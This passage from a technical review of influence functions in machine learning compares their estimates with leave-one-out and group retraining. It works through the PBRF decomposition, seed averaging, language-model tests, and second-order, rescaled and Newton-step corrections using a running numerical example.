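Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a more specific explanation. They argue that in neural networks, the formula accurately estimates something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining with a warm start.
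- **Proximity gap:** damping holds the parameters near their trained values, which ordinary retraining does not do.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
- **Linearization error:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** LiSSA and similar methods compute the inverse-Hessian product inexactly.

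The quantity that Bae and colleagues propose instead, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), leaves out the three gaps. It starts from the trained model and asks which nearby parameters would fit the chosen example worse while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Formally, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's output for training input xᵢ, and the Bregman divergence D measures how far that output is from the trained model's. The middle term falls as the loss on z rises, which cancels z's share of the training objective. The last term penalizes distance from the trained parameters, with λ equal to the damping. For common losses, the first term amounts to training on the trained model's predictions instead of the true labels. The trained model already fits those predictions perfectly,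 so there is no unfinished training to continue.

Suppose the earlier fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at θ = 5, before reaching the mean of 4. Retraining without 10 moves θ to 2, a shift of −3, but −1 of that shift would have happened if training had continued on all four points. With no damping, the PBRF gives a shift of −1.67. The influence function predicts −1.25, which is much closer to the PBRF than to the result of retraining. If training had reached 4, the PBRF and retraining would both have given −2.

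Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, in tasks ranging from logistic regression to language modelling. For logistic regression, all five were small. In neural networks, the three gaps were the largest, and the other two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. On MNIST, they compared the predicted changes in test loss with those from retraining from the original initialization, retraining from a warm start, and the PBRF. The Pearson correlations were −0.55, 0.22 and 0.98 for a network with two hidden layers, and 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the errors. They also found that the linearization error shrank as networks became wider.

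These results support the claim that the formula is a good local approximation. However, it matches the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF around the conditions under which people compute influence. Even so, LiSSA sometimes disagreed with modified retraining of this kind in Klochkov and Liu's comparison. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but finding out how a model would have turned out without an example still requires an estimate of leave-one-out retraining.

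### Averaging over many training runs

Low correlations with retraining might also reflect random variation between training runs. A random seed determines a network's initialization and the order of its training data, and both affect its final parameters. Suppose removing an example changes a prediction by 0.01, while predictions vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one run with the example and one without it gives a typical error of about 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Even with 200 runs of each kind, the difference between the averages would typically be off by about 0.01.

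In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) compared predicted and actual leave-one-out results for a small network trained on UCI Concrete, a regression data set. The correlation was close to 0 for single runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They attributed the low single-run correlation to noise. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the higher correlation did not depend on a warm start or on matching the training runs.

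The predictions in this experiment came from unrolled differentiation, not the influence function. Unrolled differentiation follows every training step to calculate how changing one example's weight would change the final parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including convergence to a local minimum, its result approaches the influence function's estimate, except in directions where the loss is completely flat. In a separate experiment on UCI Concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions would therefore plausibly also predict the averaged effects, at least for small networks trained for long enough.

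Given this finding, the near-zero correlation with single runs from scratch in the earlier tests cannot show that the estimates are wrong, because even an accurate prediction of the average effect could have a correlation that low. But the average effect may also be of little use for predicting any one retrained model.

### Relevance in language models

For language models, repeating leave-one-out retraining hundreds of times per example would take far too much compute. Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether influential sentences contain the property that a model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences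 plausibly made the difference on those questions, so a good method should rank these sentences highly.

On average, the three approximations they tested gave higher scores to sentences with the target property, but the ten top-ranked sentences for each question often lacked it. To focus on the property, the ranking used each sentence's influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one. For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten had the property when it concerned quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% on a general text collection and 26% on Wikipedia.

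Many of the other sentences were related. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself" without containing a reflexive pronoun. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences under one method mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have truly influenced the model, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

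This experiment tests whether the estimates identify relevant sentences, but not whether they predict how much removing a sentence changes the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole sets of sentences and never measured what any one sentence contributed. They also rescaled every gradient to the same length before comparing them, which discards information needed to predict the size of the change. They trained with only one seed, so some differences between the full and filtered models may be due to chance.

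## How well the estimates match retraining without a group of examples

Many questions about training data concern groups, such as all the examples from one hospital or one annotator. The influence function predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the predicted effects of removing each member alone. A single list with one number per training example therefore gives a prediction for every possible group. The group of a given size with the largest predicted effect is also easy to find, because it consists of the examples with the largest individual predicted effects.

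Actual effects do not add up in this way. In the earlier fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the formula predicts a shift of 0.25 for removing 3 and −1.5 for removing 10, or −1.25 for removing both. Removing both actually lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The prediction is half the actual shift because the two points contributed half of the curvature, and the formula still divides by the curvature of all four. The actual effects of removing each point alone, 0.33 and −2, also add up to only −1.67.

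Let g be the sum of the group's loss gradients divided by n, and let H_G be the sum of their Hessians divided by n. The influence function and the Newton step then predict these changes in the parameters:

influence function: H⁻¹g

Newton step: (H − H_G)⁻¹g

The Newton step recomputes the Hessian without the group. In the example, g is −1.25, H is 1 and H_G is 0.5, so the step gives −1.25/0.5 = −2.5. It is exact for any squared loss, because the risk is quadratic. But it requires a new inverse for every group, and its estimates are no longer additive.

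One example in a large data set usually contributes little to the Hessian, so the two estimates nearly agree. But a cluster of similar examples can supply most of the curvature in some direction. Removing one of them then changes the model little because the others remain, while removing all of them can change it a great deal.

### Groups of up to a quarter of the data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well the estimates match retraining without a group of examples. They trained logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters on five data sets. Four of these (diabetes, Enron, dog-fish and MNIST) came from the 2017 paper. The fifth, CDR, contains sentences that mention a chemical and a disease, and the model predicts whether the chemical causes the disease.

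They tried to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible by building groups whose members would act together. The groups contained examples that

- had similar values of one feature,
- clustered together by their features,
- clustered together by their gradients,
- came at random from one class,
- came at random from the whole data set,
- had large positive predicted effects on a test example's loss, or
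- had large negative predicted effects on it.

Each of the first five methods produced 100 groups, ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Each of the last two produced 100 groups for each of six test examples. That made 1,700 groups per data set, though somewhat fewer for MNIST because each digit makes up only about a tenth of the images.

Koh and colleagues retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out, and measured the change in the model's score for a test example, the test loss, and the self-loss (the total loss on the removed examples). The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, even though many predictions were far from the right size. The hundredfold range of group sizes may account for some of this correlation, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects.

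The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. In the fit to four numbers, if the test point is 3, removing 3 and 10 is predicted to lower its loss by 1.25. This is impossible because the loss is only 0.5 and cannot be negative. The fit actually moves from 4 to 1.5, past the test point, and the loss rises by 0.625. Because the loss curves upward, it lies above the straight line that the formula follows. This makes rises larger than predicted and falls smaller, which counteracts the usual underestimate when the loss falls. Koh and colleagues reduced this error by first predicting the new parameters and then computing the test loss at those parameters.

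The formula tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group. If second copies of 3 and 10 are added, the predicted rise in the mean is 1.25, but the actual rise is only 0.83, because the new points also add curvature. The second-order term in the series is −0.625 for both removal and addition, so it enlarges the drop from removal and reduces the rise from addition. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) likewise corrects the estimate with a quadratic term that has the same sign in both cases.

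### Splitting the error at the Newton step

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues divided the error into two parts:

actual effect − predicted effect = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − predicted effect).

The first part arises because the Hessian changes as the parameters move. Koh and colleagues prove a bound on it that shrinks as the cube of the regularized risk's lowest curvature grows. This part was small on all four data sets where they computed the Newton step, though it was largest on the diabetes data. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from the second part, the failure to update the Hessian for the missing examples.

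Suppose the group supplies a share s of the curvature in some direction. If that direction is independent of the others, the Newton step multiplies the influence function's predicted shift along it by 1/(1 − s). Regularization limits this factor because the penalty's curvature remains whichever examples are removed. If the penalty has curvature λ and the training loss has curvature at most σ, s cannot exceed σ/(σ + λ), so the factor cannot exceed 1 + σ/λ.

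When the group consists of copies of one example and the model is a binary linear classifier such as logistic regression, this limit guarantees that the Newton estimate of the effect on a test example's score is between 1 and 1 + σ/λ times the predicted effect. For self-loss, a similar result holds for any group, with an upper limit of 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²), apart from a third-order term. On a plot of predicted effects against Newton estimates, the points therefore lie between two lines through the origin. As long as the Newton step is accurate, the influence function can only underestimate the effect in these cases.

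The cones are too wide to explain the high correlations. If σ/λ is 100, the Newton estimate can be up to 101 times the predicted effect for copies of one example and 5,151 times for self-loss. Koh and colleagues chose weak regularization by cross-validation, which made their cones wide, but the measured effects followed a narrow curve. Stronger regularization raised the correlation, which is consistent with the theory.

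### How the ranking can fail

Outside these special cases, the estimates are not guaranteed to be too small or to rank groups well. Even for copies of single examples, the ranking can fail because the factor 1/(1 − s) differs between groups. For example, a model with squared loss and no regularization might have two independent directions. Group A supplies 90% of the curvature in the first direction, and removing it has a predicted effect of 1 on a test example's score. Group B supplies 10% of the curvature in the second direction, and removing it has a predicted effect of 2. Removing A leaves a tenth of the curvature in the first direction, so its actual effect is 1/0.1 = 10. The actual effect of removing B is 2/0.9, or about 2.2. The formula ranks B first, but removing A has more than four times the effect.

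Koh and colleagues built a data set from repeated copies of four points on two perpendicular axes. When they plotted the predicted effects of removing groups of these points against Newton estimates, the groups fell on two separate lines, so a small predicted effect did not imply a small Newton estimate.

Removing a group can also move the parameters in a different direction from the one the formula predicts. Suppose a group supplies 90% of the curvature along the first parameter and 10% along the second, and the formula predicts a shift of 1 in each. The actual shifts are 10 and 1.1. For a test example whose score is the first parameter minus twice the second, the predicted effect is 1 − 2 = −1, but the actual effect is 10 − 2.2 = 7.8, which has the opposite sign.

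Koh and colleagues showed this rotation with 120 synthetic points in 60 dimensions. They picked the pairs of points for which the influence function and the Newton step disagreed most about direction, then solved for a test point that made the two sets of estimates nearly uncorrelated. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the example shows that it can happen but not how often it happens in real data.

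### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also studied groups that they had not constructed. The labels in CDR came from 28 labelling functions, rules that each label only some of the examples. For each rule, the researchers treated the examples it had labelled as one group. The predicted and actual effects of removing each group on the overall test loss had a Spearman correlation of 1.

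Rules with higher coverage, which labelled more examples, had more influence. Precision, the proportion of a rule's labels that were correct, did not predict influence. This is partly because each rule could assign only one of the two labels, so removing a rule with high coverage shifted the balance between the classes, which helped the model on one class and hurt it on the other. Koh and colleagues do not present the link with coverage as causal, and concluding from it that precision is unimportant would be risky.

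The other case was MultiNLI, 392,702 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each group was the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers. Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, even though one worker wrote 35,000. Workers whose examples improved performance on some genres tended to lower it on others.

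These correlations are lower than those for the constructed groups but still high enough to help identify influential contributors. However, the model, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors, got only 50.4% of the test examples right, so the same workers might have quite different effects on a better model.

### Second-order group influence

Koh and colleagues asked why the correlation was so strong on real data and whether it would hold for neural networks. One response was to improve the estimate. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds the second-order term of the series. It also keeps the weights of the training examples summing to one, which multiplies the first-order estimate for a group of k examples by n/(n − k). The second-order term depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole training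 set. In the fit to four numbers, the factor is 2 and the second-order term is zero because every point has the same curvature, so the estimate is exactly −2.5.

They tested the method on logistic regression, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the data. On MNIST, the second-order estimate almost always improved the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 40% when random groups exceeded 36% of the data, but it made little difference for small random groups. For groups from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every size. These gains must come from the second-order term, because the factor n/(n − k) is the same for all groups of one size and cannot affect the correlation among them.

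The new term depends on pairs of examples, so picking the examples with the largest individual effects no longer finds the most influential group. Basu and colleagues search for that group with an approximate optimization. On synthetic data, this found groups with higher influence than the ranking did, but Basu and colleagues measured influence with their own second-order estimate, not by retraining.

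On a neural network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with retraining. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) reports better agreement, with Pearson correlations above 0.75 between summed single influences and retraining for groups of up to 200 nodes in a graph. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) reports Spearman's ρ and R², which unlike a correlation penalizes errors of scale. It uses the PBRF as the reference instead of ordinary retraining, so its results concern a local change to the trained model.

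### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence function uses some of the Newton step's information while remaining additive. It takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the largest share of the curvature that the example contributes in any direction. Computing h takes little extra work, and the method needs no new inverse for each group.

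The tests used logistic regression on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, and removed 0.1% to 5% of the data. The rescaled estimates were clearly more accurate than ordinary influence on every task and usually close to the Newton step, though they were less accurate on the sound recordings than on the other data. On film reviews, the two methods gave similar results when there were many more examples than parameters, but ordinary influence became less accurate as the number of examples fell. Strong regularization also made the methods' results more similar, because it leaves each example with a smaller share of the curvature.

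Rescaling corrects for the curvature that each example supplies alone, but not for the curvature that similar examples supply together. Suppose that group A in the ranking example has 90 identical examples and group B has 10. Suppose also that each example supplies 1% of the curvature in its direction, and that both groups are a tiny part of a large data set. The table compares the estimates for these groups and for removing 3 and 10 from the four numbers.

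| Estimate | Removing 3 and 10 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaled influence | −1.67 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| Second-order influence | −2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Newton step | −2.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Actual effect | −2.5 | 10 | 2.2 |

Only the Newton step ranks A above B. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem on the accuracy of rescaling assumes that the gradients and Hessians of different examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so it does not apply to groups of copies. This assumption is more plausible for models with many parameters and varied data.

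Rescaling also suggests why the rankings were so good. If most examples have a similar factor 1/(1 − h), ordinary influence is roughly a constant multiple of the rescaled estimate. Where the rescaled estimate is accurate, ordinary influence then ranks groups well but underestimates their effects, because the factor is always greater than 1. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the relationship between ordinary influence and the actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen. Ordinary influence ranked groups wrongly there, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

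This explanation fits the evidence, but it does not show why so many real data sets would have similar factors. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed at most 5% of the data, so their results do not show that the explanation holds for the groups of up to 25% removed in the 2019 experiments.

### When the Newton step beats influence

The 2019 bounds rely on regularization to keep the curvature from getting too low anywhere, and they grow with 1/λ³. Practitioners usually weaken regularization as they collect more data, so these bounds can grow even while the actual error shrinks. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) addresses the gap in accuracy between the two methods. Its analysis requires a lower limit on the curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends, and requires the Hessian to change slowly along that step.

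They apply this result to logistic regression with p parameters, n independent examples and k removed examples. The features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the best parameters for the whole population have a length that stays bounded as n grows. Both k and p must be much smaller than √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the average errors in the parameters over random groups then grow as follows:

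Newton step's distance from retraining: kp/n²

Newton step's distance from the influence function: (k^1.5 p^0.5 + k^0.5 p^1.5)/n²

Dividing the influence function's rate by the Newton step's rate gives √(k/p) + √(p/k). With 100 parameters and one removed example, the ratio is about 10, so the Newton step is much closer to retraining. With 100 removed examples, the ratio is 2, and the constants that these rates leave out could decide which method is better. For the worst-case group, the rates are (k² + kp)/n² for the Newton step and (k² + k^0.5 p^1.5)/n² for the influence function, so they guarantee the Newton step a clear advantage only when p is much larger than k.

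The same paper multiplies the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), the factor in second-order group influence, a correction that matters for large random groups. When 250 of 1,000 points are removed from a mean, ordinary influence underestimates the shift by 25%, the rescaled estimate underestimates it by 24.9%, and the doubly rescaled estimate overestimates it by 0.1%. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments on synthetic data and film reviews, the doubly rescaled estimate was substantially more accurate than the other two and remained additive.

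The theorem explains why the Newton step can be much more accurate than influence, but not why rank correlations were high on real data. It describes only the length of the parameter error, but a ranking also depends on the error's direction and on how the error varies between groups. The 2019 experiments also fell far outside the theorem's conditions. For the diabetes data, √n is about 141, but the model had 127 features and the largest groups contained 5,000 patients. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates to hold for larger random groups but have not proved it, and most of the groups in those experiments were not random.
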